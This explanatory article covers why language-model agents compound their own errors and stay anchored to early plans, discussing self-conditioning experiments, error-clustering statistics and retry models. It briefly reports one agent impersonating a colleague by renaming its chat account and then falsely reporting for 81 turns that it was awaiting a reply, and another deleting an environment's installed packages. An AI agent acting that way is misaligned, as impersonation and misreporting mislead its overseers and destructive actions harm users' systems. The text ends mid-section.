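# Why language-model agents repeat their own errors and hold on to early plans

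## How an agent's past becomes part of its input

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, with a large language model choosing each step. Agents repair software, search the web and operate other programs, and a single run can include hundreds of actions. On long runs, they are known to repeat their mistakes or carry on with an early plan after the results have ruled it out. This behaviour can have more than one cause, but most explanations begin with how an agent keeps track of its work. The model retains nothing between steps. At each step, it receives the run so far as a text, much of which it wrote, and continues that text.

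### The agent loop

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each possible token, a word or a fragment of one, is to come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on all the text so far, so researchers say that the model conditions on the text. Labels mark which parts came from the user and which from the model, but the same computation covers both. A sentence the model wrote earlier can therefore affect the next token, just as a sentence from the user can.

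*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that runs the model's actions and controls what text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model responds with a message to the user instead.

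A turn is one pass through this loop, consisting of a call to the model and whatever comes back. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's request to the final message, but most experiments on agents' errors use the narrower sense.) The history is the text that grows from turn to turn.

Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, because the server can reuse its computation from the previous call only if the opening text is identical. So when a user changes the agent's permissions halfway through a run, the harness adds a message at the end and leaves the earlier one unchanged. For the same reason, a failed command from turn 3 is normally still in the prompt, word for word, at turn 40. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. As the history approaches that limit, Codex compacts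 it, replacing it with a shorter list of items that stands for the run so far.

Harnesses differ in whether they keep a model's earlier reasoning in its input. Many current models are reasoning-trained, meaning that their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to make them write out long reasoning before they answer. Codex appends that reasoning to the history in encrypted form, next to the tool request it led to. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning-trained models in a set-up that dropped the reasoning from earlier turns and kept only the answers. Two agents built on the same model can therefore receive quite different records of their earlier turns.

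### One run, four explanations

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to raise a web server's timeout from 30 to 60 seconds. In its first turn, the agent writes a plan to edit the settings file in the config folder, then tries to open config/server.yaml. The harness returns an error because there is no config folder. In the second turn, the agent tries config/server.yml and gets the same error. In the third, it creates a config folder, writes a new server.yaml there with a timeout of 60, and reports that the job is done. The server reads its settings from a different file, so it still times out after 30 seconds.

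The errors in the first two turns could be chance. If an agent picks a wrong command once in every twenty turns, a large enough set of runs will include two wrong commands in a row, even if the first has no effect on the second.

Context length is another possible cause of the error, though an unlikely one after only two turns. If the model made the same guess at turn 200, after 100,000 tokens of log files, it might misread an error message that it would have handled properly at the start. This long-context degradation can happen without any earlier mistake.

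Self-conditioning requires an earlier error by the agent. On this account, the agent's second wrong path became more likely because its first was already in the history. The model continues a text, and another failed command fits a text that already contains one. Sinha and colleagues named the effect and tested for it by planting errors in the history.

The third turn shows a different problem, plan anchoring. Creating the folder was not a slip, and the command worked, but the plan from turn 1 still determined the agent's action after an error message had ruled that plan out. The plan may have been reasonable when the agent wrote it, since many servers keep their settings in a folder of that name.

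Real agents also do this, on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of these, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Plan anchoring could explain this, but so could agents losing track of things in a long input. Transcripts alone can't separate these effects, because each shows only one history and one outcome. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the history and compare many runs.

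| Effect | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Independent errors adding up | The error rate at a given turn stays the same whatever the history contains |
| Long-context degradation | The error rate rises with length even when every earlier turn is correct |
| Self-conditioning | At equal length, the error rate rises with the number of the agent's own errors in the history |
| Plan anchoring | An agent that has the plan in its history disregards a contrary observation, while an agent that gets the same observation without the plan acts on it |

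### If errors were independent

The first row of the table is the natural baseline. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^n. It falls to one half at n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues give the general form, ln(s)/ln(p) for any success rate s, and draw an optimistic conclusion from it. In this example, raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

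Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, was first to put forward the pessimistic reading, in a March 2023 debate there, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). He argued on a slide that autoregressive language models, whose output goes back in as input, are doomed. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun (2024) repeated the slide in *Objective-Driven AI* and added that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

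The formula's prediction is less pessimistic when e is small. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-5, a reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, could look up and add 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. If the model never corrected its mistakes, that accuracy would require an error rate of about one in ten thousand per addition.

The formula also makes two questionable assumptions, that the error rate is the same at every step regardless of what came before, and that no error can be corrected. In an interview that the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun acknowledged the first, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

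The second drew criticism early. In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. Another participant expected recovery to depend on the training text. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, and a model can learn from them how to recover from its own slips. Scientific papers seldom show a mistake and its correction, so they give a model far fewer examples of recovery to learn from.

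Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but proposes a different model, in which a run is either on track or off track and has some chance at each step of getting back. If the chance of leaving the track is 1% per step and the chance of returning is 10%, about 91% of runs are on track at any given step in the long run. Without recovery, only 37% would still be on track after 100 steps. The long-run share is sensitive to the chance of returning, and drops to two thirds if that chance is 2%.

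Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, checked the constant-rate assumption by comparing agents' success with the length of their tasks, measured by the time a human needs. The data came from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per human-minute fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. At a constant rate, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

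Ord has since changed position and now holds that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind cannot support that conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half the tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure at each step and the other half a constant 1% risk, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 50 steps, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average risk has fallen to about 1.1%, although no agent has become more reliable. The average can decline in this way even when the risk within each task is rising. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, but Zhao prefers an experiment that observes the same task at several lengths. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success falls faster than p^n for some agents, but this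 may not mean that the failure rate rises during a task, since the longer tasks may be harder per step.

Under the formula, the chance that a run contains no error is the chance that turn 1 is right, times the chance that turn 2 is right given a correct turn 1, and so on to the end. Each factor is conditional on a history without errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bound the reliability of a chain of checked steps without assuming that the steps are independent. Long-context degradation can lower the chance of an error-free run, but self-conditioning cannot, because it requires an earlier error.

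If agents never recovered from errors, self-conditioning would not change how many tasks they complete, because the first error would already have made the run fail. It lowers the completion rate by making later turns less accurate in runs that could still have recovered. A count of flawless runs will not show this effect, but it can show up in turn accuracy, which is the share of runs in which the update at a given turn is correct, regardless of what happened before.

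## A controlled test of self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of past errors from that of length, so they used a task simple enough that they could write the history themselves. They published the experiment in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2026.

### The running sum

At the start of a run, the model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a random whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it is given one word and must look up the word's number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total, without writing out any working. In a sample conversation with two words per turn, "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, so the correct reply is 57. The next pair, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), brings the total to −39.

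An agent usually has to make a plan and find the facts it needs, and it can fail at either. In the running sum, the prompt contains all the facts and the words arrive in the order the model must process them, so the model only has to execute. It can work out each new answer from the previous total and the new word, without consulting older turns.

Suppose a model incorrectly replies 56 to the first pair and then −40 to the second. The second total is also wrong, but the model correctly subtracted 96 from its previous total, so the second turn counts as correct in turn accuracy. Task accuracy at a given turn is the share of runs with no errors up to that point, so it excludes this run from the first turn onward. Horizon length is the turn at which task accuracy falls to a chosen level, usually one half.

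Sinha and colleagues first let the models continue from their own earlier answers. Most made almost no errors on the first step, but their task accuracy then fell quickly. Even Qwen3-32B's fell below 50% within 15 turns. Kellogg (2025), describing the published chart, puts that model's horizon length at roughly 12 turns.

When a model only had to look up the number for a word, or only had to add two numbers, it was almost always right, even over long runs. But when it was given each number directly and had to add it to its own last total, its accuracy slowly declined. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was keeping the total up to date, and that looking up numbers at the same time made this harder.

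Task accuracy counts only runs with no errors, so its drop is not evidence of self-conditioning. If half the runs are still error-free after 15 turns, accuracy per turn averages about 95.5% when there are no earlier errors, because 0.955^15 is about one half. Occasional errors that don't depend on earlier ones are enough to produce this drop, perhaps along with the effect of longer inputs.

Turn accuracy, which also includes runs that have already gone wrong, declined over time too. Some models were still nearly perfect after 100 turns, but their turn accuracy fell steadily after that. By then the history was longer and contained more mistakes, so either could have caused the decline.

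### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of history length by replacing the model's past answers with their own, in the same format. They set the share of wrong answers, called the induced error rate, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and nearly the same length, but differed in how many answers were wrong.

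When the induced error rate is zero, every earlier total is correct, so any loss of accuracy by turn 100 points to long-context degradation. Smaller models lost accuracy in this condition, but three much larger ones, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were still almost perfect at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 then fell further as the induced error rate went up. Length cannot explain this further fall, because every history was the same length. The evidence is clearest for the three largest models, which had almost no trouble with a correct history of 99 turns but became less accurate as the share of wrong answers increased. The exception was a set of reasoning-trained Qwen3 models, whose accuracy was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

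Taken literally, turn accuracy would count it as an error if a model noticed the wrong totals and returned to the true one, because the model would not have made the expected update. This is very unlikely to explain the result, since finding the true total would mean adding as many as 100 numbers in a single reply, and even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six without written reasoning.

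Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect is related to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Their prompt relies on this ability, since it begins with a few solved examples. The 99 earlier turns in effect add 99 more. If many of those turns contain wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation of the text.

The results at very high error rates may also have a more mundane explanation. When almost none of the earlier answers agree with the dictionary, the history is evidence that the task differs from the one the prompt described. A model that stops following the stated rule may then be adapting to its examples rather than becoming careless. This explanation is weaker at low error rates, where most of the history still follows the rule. Low rates are also closer to ordinary use. An agent that makes one error in 50 turns has a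 history that is 2% wrong. The size of the effect at such rates matters more in practice than the collapse in accuracy after a history full of errors.

### A numerical example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and that each past error adds two percentage points to that chance. After one error the chance is 3%, and after two it is 5%. If m(t) is the expected number of errors after t steps, then

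m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.01 + 0.02 × m(t), starting from m(0) = 0,

which gives m(n) = 0.5 × (1.02^n − 1). The table compares 100 steps of this process with 100 steps at a constant 1%.

| Over 100 steps | Constant 1% | 1% plus 2 points per past error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Chance of no error | 37% | 37% |
| Chance of at most two errors | 92% | 63% |

As expected, the chance of a run with no errors is the same in both columns, 0.99^100, or about 37%. All the additional errors occur in the other 63% of runs, where the average rises from 1.6 errors to 4.9.

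In the running sum, a wrong total stays wrong unless a later mistake cancels it, so the additional errors would hardly matter. But if a task can still succeed after two errors, the additional errors lower the success rate in the example by 29 points. Many agent tasks are more like this second case, because the agent can recover from some errors. A coding agent can undo a bad edit or rerun the tests, and a shopping agent can go back to the search page.

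### From sums to agents

The running sum has one correct reply at every turn, whereas real tasks often allow several good plans that differ in the number and difficulty of their steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this difference and regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. They also note that the results describe current models and might change with training on the task.

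Another problem is that the planted errors may not resemble the mistakes a model would make by itself. A long list of wrong sums might be unusual enough to have an effect that a few natural slips would not. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a forum post, lists unfamiliar input as a possible cause of failure alongside self-conditioning. Developers have probably trained models mostly on tasks much shorter than those people now give to agents, so a model may be less competent after a long history of model-written text, even a correct one. Unfamiliar length can't explain the further fall in the running-sum experiment, because the correct histories were just as long.

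To see whether something similar happens in realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues searched AgentErrorBench, a published collection of failed agent runs with notes on what went wrong. They looked for notes describing an agent that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. The categories included plans that became illogical because of earlier errors, and cases where the agent misjudged its progress based on its own previous output. In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

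| Benchmark | What the agent does | Failures judged similar to self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that require tools and web searches | about 20% |
| ALFWorld | Carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation | about 48% |
| WebShop | Finds and buys products in a simulated online shop | about 33% |

These figures are weak evidence. Sinha and colleagues assigned the cases by hand, and they acknowledge that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such a run is correct. The notes cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent made the same kind of mistake and recovered. Like other transcripts, they also can't be used to separate self-conditioning from plan anchoring. An agent that keeps rewording a hopeless search could be doing either, or could be unable to think of anything better.

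### Tests with natural errors

Several papers from 2026 compare histories that contain a model's own answers with histories that do not. In *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026), models answered chains of questions in which they had to keep to the same time period throughout. When the history contained correct answers, accuracy on the last question improved as chains grew, up to a moderate length. When it contained the model's own answers, accuracy was consistently lower and fell quickly as chains grew.

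This matches the running-sum result, but with natural errors. However, a correct answer about a given year also indicates which year the conversation concerns. This cue probably matters, because models failed to keep to the period in a third condition where the history contained only the questions. Part of the gap may therefore come from useful information in the correct answers rather than from harm done by the wrong ones.

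Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, removed all of the model's earlier replies from the conversation. The first of two studies used 48 math word problems, each split across four to nine turns. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of them when given only the user's messages and 69% when also given its own earlier replies. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 35% and 6%. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

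The models' earlier replies could do harm even when they were appropriate. A model could reply that it needed more information, which was sensible until the last piece arrived. With such replies in its history, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information at the final turn, when it had everything it needed. Some of what looks like self-conditioning on errors may therefore be a more general tendency of models to continue patterns in their own output.

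In Şenol's second study, which is closer in length to the running sum, three models tracked budgets, stock levels and similar records through 100-turn conversations. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy after turn 20 was between 65% and 71%. Harder questions cannot explain the drop, because it also occurred in conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout.

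This decline is much steeper than the one in the first study, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The summary is shorter than the history, leaves out the model's earlier replies and gives the model the correct state, all at once. Şenol therefore concludes that the study does not separate the effects of length, the number of updates and accumulated errors. The study also scored each answer against the correct state rather than the model's previous answer, so one misjudged delivery could make several later answers wrong even if the model handled every later update correctly.

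### Carrying an error forward or making a new one

That difference in scoring matters a lot in the closest follow-up to the running sum, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026). The study gave Qwen3 models a ledger of 400 records, one per turn, without letting them reason in writing. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy a code and increase a counter by one. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum.

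Qwen3-8B made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of the model's past replies, from step 100 or just after, so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. The altered reply did not lead to new counting errors. The counter still went up by one each time, so those later steps would count as correct under turn accuracy.

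This result differs from that of the running-sum experiment, but Serval sees no contradiction. Adding one is far easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total, and the counter may need only the previous line. Serval also planted only one error, while the running-sum experiment could fill much of the history with them. Self-conditioning in the strict sense may depend on both a step hard enough for the model to get wrong and enough past errors to affect it.

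The duplicates provide some evidence that errors can become more common even when the model has made no earlier mistake. In an analysis added after seeing the data, Serval counted only steps where the model had not yet made any error. The rate of duplicate-recognition errors still rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% after it, and a second machine gave similar figures. However, the later rate is based on only five errors, and the task also became harder, because codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier could reappear only late in the run.

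Two other papers tested what happens when the history contains a wrong answer to the question the model must answer next. *Pigeonholing* (2026) used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Across seven open-weight models, more than 75% of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the context. With four options and one earlier mistake, a model picking among the wrong options at random would repeat that mistake a third of the time.

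In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), the share of problems that small coding models solved fell by 6.1 percentage points when their input included their own failed program. A similar amount of code from other problems did not lower it. The paper attributes the drop to self-conditioning and rules out the mere presence of extra code as the cause. But the code from other problems was correct, so the comparison changed both the correctness of the code and the problem it was for, and it cannot isolate the effect of the model's error.

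In both these tests, a model could fail by copying an old answer to the same question. Each turn of the running sum requires a new calculation, so a higher error rate there is better evidence that earlier mistakes make a model less reliable on new work.

### A wrong record and a wrong world

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers established self-conditioning in experiments with planted histories and no outside environment. In the running-sum task, the last total in the history is both a record of what the model did and the value it has to work from, so planting a wrong total changes both.

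A working agent's history is separate from the state of its environment. A bad edit stays in the file whether or not the history mentions it. In one simulated environment that Pakhomov and colleagues used, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of those the environment still held a wrong value that a tool had earlier confirmed as set. Such a value can make a later step fail even if nothing in the history looks like a mistake. Errors would then follow errors without any self-conditioning, and an experiment that edits only the history would not reveal the cause.

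## Do errors cluster in real agent runs, and why

In ordinary agent runs, where researchers don't control where errors occur, wrong steps tend strongly to follow other wrong steps. Self-conditioning would produce this clustering, but so would a mix of easy and hard tasks, or errors that leave the environment in a worse state. Clustering is evidence of self-conditioning only to the extent that a study rules out these other causes.

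### How often wrong steps follow wrong steps

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. In the software and terminal runs, every step is labelled correct or incorrect. A step is labelled incorrect only if the agent committed to a decision or action rather than just reading something, the choice was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from any route that could still solve the task.

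| Chance that a step is wrong | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

An agent that had just made an error was 11 to 14 times as likely to get the next step wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread through a run.

Other studies find smaller differences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) covers models' written reasoning rather than agent runs. The models lost track of the state they were following in 3.1% of steps after a correct step, and in 8.9% of steps after one where they had already lost track. Wang and colleagues' collection of such results also includes a 2024 paper on SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents. With GPT-4, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit.

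None of these studies randomly assigned which steps would fail. An edit that has failed once is more likely to be difficult, so the success rate should be lower after a failure even if the failure had no effect on the agent.

### How a mixture of runs produces clusters

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in 90% of runs the agent gets each step wrong with a probability of 1%. In the other 10%, where the task is too hard for it, the probability is 45%. Past errors have no influence in any run. The probability that two given steps in a row are both wrong is

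0.9 × 0.01^2 + 0.1 × 0.45^2 = 0.0203,

and the probability that a given step is wrong is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.054.

A step is wrong 37.7% of the time after an error (0.0203 divided by 0.054) and 3.6% of the time after a correct step.

These percentages are close to the ones for software engineering, although no error in the example makes another more likely. An error is only evidence that the run is a hard one. The chance of a hard run is 10% before the agent has done anything and 83% after one wrong step.

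Errors are also spread unevenly across real runs. Rahman and colleagues released 2,416 of the software-engineering and computer-use runs as training data, and 1,328 of these contain no incorrect step. The computer-use runs average 31 steps. If each step had a 5.3% chance of being the first error, only about 18% of runs of that length would be error-free. Variation in length would raise that share somewhat, but the actual share is 55%. Either the runs differed in risk from the start, or the first error raised the risk for the rest of the run, not just for the next step. Such a lasting rise could be self-conditioning, but the step labels aren't enough to distinguish it from differences that existed from the start.

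Combining domains skewed another result in the same data. When Rahman and colleagues pooled all the runs, agents that noticed their first mistake appeared less likely to solve the task. But most of the noticing happened in computer use, where agents rarely recovered whether they noticed or not. Within each domain, noticing made a difference of no more than two percentage points. The clustering figures separate the two domains but still combine different tasks and models.

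The same problem affects software that tries to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines whether such predictors detect trouble in a particular run or only recognise hard tasks. Wang and colleagues report that almost every comparison used to score the predictors was between runs of different tasks, and that early predictions were close to chance when comparing attempts at the same task.

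### Damage outside the text

An error can also lead to later errors by damaging the environment. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the agent deleted its environment's installed packages, which later commands may need.

The step labels partly protect against this because they apply to the agent's decisions, not the environment's responses. A command that fails through no fault of the agent need not count as an error. But a damaged environment can also make good decisions harder to find, which can increase the agent's own errors.

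Under the labelling rule, one mistake may also count as several. An agent that decides to repair the wrong file can spend five steps editing it, and each edit leads away from a solution. Rahman and colleagues had a language model sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. The sorting doesn't show whether a mistake followed from an earlier one through the agent's text, its plan or the environment. Distinguishing between these requires experiments that vary the history and the environment separately.

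### Repeated runs of the same task

Comparing several runs by the same model on the same task removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, made this comparison for 488 combinations of model and task. Lee identified each task's canonical path, the set of tool calls that successful runs tend to share, and measured how closely each run followed it. After a call off the path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, more than double the usual rate.

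Successful and failed runs did not differ detectably in how closely they followed the path during the first half of the run. A difference appeared only later, which Lee takes as evidence that the failed runs did not simply begin badly. A mixture of easy and hard tasks cannot explain the result either, so it supports the claim that one deviation leads to another better than the pooled figures do.

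It is still unclear whether the history is responsible. A call off the path may not be an error, and an agent that has chosen an unusual route will probably make several unusual calls in a row because the route requires them. Each call may also change the environment for the next.

Lee also tested a remedy in which a monitor restarted the third of runs that had followed the path least closely by their midpoint. This raised their success rate by 8.8 points. But restarting normally removes the old plan, the errors in the history and any damage to the environment together, so removing any of them could explain the improvement.

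### Success that falls faster than independent errors predict

Some researchers infer clustering from success rates alone. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need. The analysis treats a medium task as equivalent to two short ones and a long task as equivalent to four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it should have completed 0.758^4, or 33%, of the long ones, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks and 12.1% of medium ones, compared with a predicted 28.6%. The paper attributes these gaps to positively correlated errors, because an agent that has taken a wrong turn tends to persist in it.

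The other results do not fit this explanation well. Eight of the ten models completed more of the long tasks than the same rule predicted. DeepSeek V3 completed 84.8%, against a prediction of 74.5%, and even Mistral Nemo completed 12.1%, against 8.2%. The rule is rough because human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes required only four to eight tool calls.

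The reasoning is also flawed. If a single error is enough to fail a task, positive correlation between errors makes success fall more slowly with length for a given average error rate, because more runs have no errors when errors are concentrated in the same runs. In the mixture example above, 67% of 30-step runs contain no error, whereas independent errors at the same average rate of 5.4% would leave only 19% error-free. This is why *The Deterministic Horizon* does not use the clustering it measured to predict a steeper decline.

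When a task tolerates a few errors, success can fall faster than p^n even if errors are independent. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, regardless of past errors, and fails a task at the third error. It completes 98.6% of 50-step tasks, so it would complete two in a row 97% of the time. But it completes a single 100-step task, with the same limit of two errors, only 92% of the time.

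*Beyond pass@1* reports that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. This could be another sign that errors are correlated, but the greater difficulty of long tasks seems to explain it at least as well, since an agent that fails so early has had less opportunity to accumulate errors.

### A model of retrying

A different kind of clustering occurs when an agent fails a whole task and tries again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent whose failed attempts stay in its history. An attempt has T steps, and all of them must succeed. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ in every later one. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and each later attempt with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of success within K attempts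 is

P(K) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)].

The term after the plus sign is the chance that the agent fails on its first attempt and then succeeds on one of the remaining K − 1.

Yang estimated ε₁ from two numbers in the *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* by Verdent, which sells a coding agent. Verdent reported that its agent resolved 76.1% of a set of software issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, three would have resolved 1 − 0.239^3, or 98.6%. The formula gives 81.2% only if p₁ is 0.113. Yang assumed eight steps per attempt and obtained an error rate of 3.4% per step in the first attempt and 23.9% in later ones, a 7.1-fold rise.

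The model's close fit, with an error below 0.001, gives it little support, although Yang presents the fit as evidence for it. Yang took p₀ directly from Verdent's first number and chose p₁ to reproduce the second. Some value of p₁ would have matched any three-attempt success rate from 76.1% to 100%.

It is also unclear whether Verdent's agent could see its failed attempts, because Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" without saying whether the earlier ones stayed in the history.

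Yang's own comparison cases suggest another explanation. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made up to five attempts at each task and started afresh every time, so no earlier failure was in their history. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five. The gap is 37 percentage points for USEagent, 35 for OpenHands and 17 for Verdent. Verdent's gap is not directly comparable because it made up to three attempts, and five allow a larger gap. But Yang's formula, applied to USEagent's results with eight steps again, makes the error rate appear to rise 2.2-fold after the first attempt, even though USEagent had no earlier failures in its history to cause a rise.

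Yang attributes the gaps for USEagent and OpenHands to task difficulty, since an agent will keep failing at tasks it cannot do. The same could be true of Verdent. Suppose its agent always solves 69.3% of the issues, solves another 13.6% half the time and never solves the remaining 17.1%. It would then resolve 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three, matching the reported figures, even if past failures had no effect on later attempts.

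Yang also proves that clearing the history before a retry always improves the chance of success. This follows directly from the assumption that ε₁ is higher than ε₀, so it is not evidence for that assumption. Yang's estimate that clearing would let Verdent's agent solve 21% more tasks is doubtful. It assumes that three fresh attempts would solve 98.6% of the issues, but the other two agents' fresh attempts solved far fewer issues than they would have if the attempts were independent.

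### Why recovery matters in long runs

In Yang's model, any error ruins the attempt. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run can recover. A run is clean, contaminated by an error that may still do harm, or irreversibly failed. The table gives the chance of moving from one state to another at each step.

| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
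| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A contaminated run eventually either becomes clean again or fails, and the chance that it fails is b/(r + b). Every error is eventually fatal if recovery is impossible (r = 0), but only one in six is fatal if b is 5% and r is 25%. Wang and colleagues use these illustrative values, with a 3% chance of a new error at each step, to show how much recovery can matter. The table below adds two intermediate cases.

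| Chance of a new error (q) | Chance of recovery (r) | Runs not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 31% |
| 3% | 5% | 31% |
| 3% | 25% | 64% |

In this example, a recovery chance of just 5% per step has the same effect as halving the rate of new errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. That is true of their example, but preventing errors works equally well if the reduction is large enough. When errors are rare, the chance of failure per step is roughly q × b/(r + b), so cutting the error rate q to a sixth has about the same effect as raising the recovery rate r from zero to 25%. Recovery is a practical target because many agents have so much room to improve at it. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake only 30.5% of the time.

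The recovery rate ranged from 72% in software engineering to 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher rate in software engineering to feedback, since a failing test can expose an error the agent overlooked. This suggests that recovery depends partly on the environment, though the two domains also differ in their tasks.

An agent can take correct steps while an earlier error remains in place, so the clustering figures don't directly measure how often runs recover. In software engineering, the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time. Yet more than 80% of the failed runs in the two domains ended on a step labelled correct.

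Self-conditioning and a damaged environment could each appear in this model as a lower chance of recovery or a higher chance of failure once a run is contaminated. Wang and colleagues compare runs that end in repetitive loops to a contaminated state that the agent rarely leaves. They cite Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business and every model had some runs that derailed. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, which is evidence against a simple lack of space as the cause. Long contexts could still have contributed, because performance can degrade well before the window is full.

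### A declining failure rate

Ord's work on METR's data appears to show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, though one might expect it to rise if errors lead to more errors.

If agents fail at a constant rate, as Ord proposed in 2025, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

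In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It gives the success rate on tasks of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

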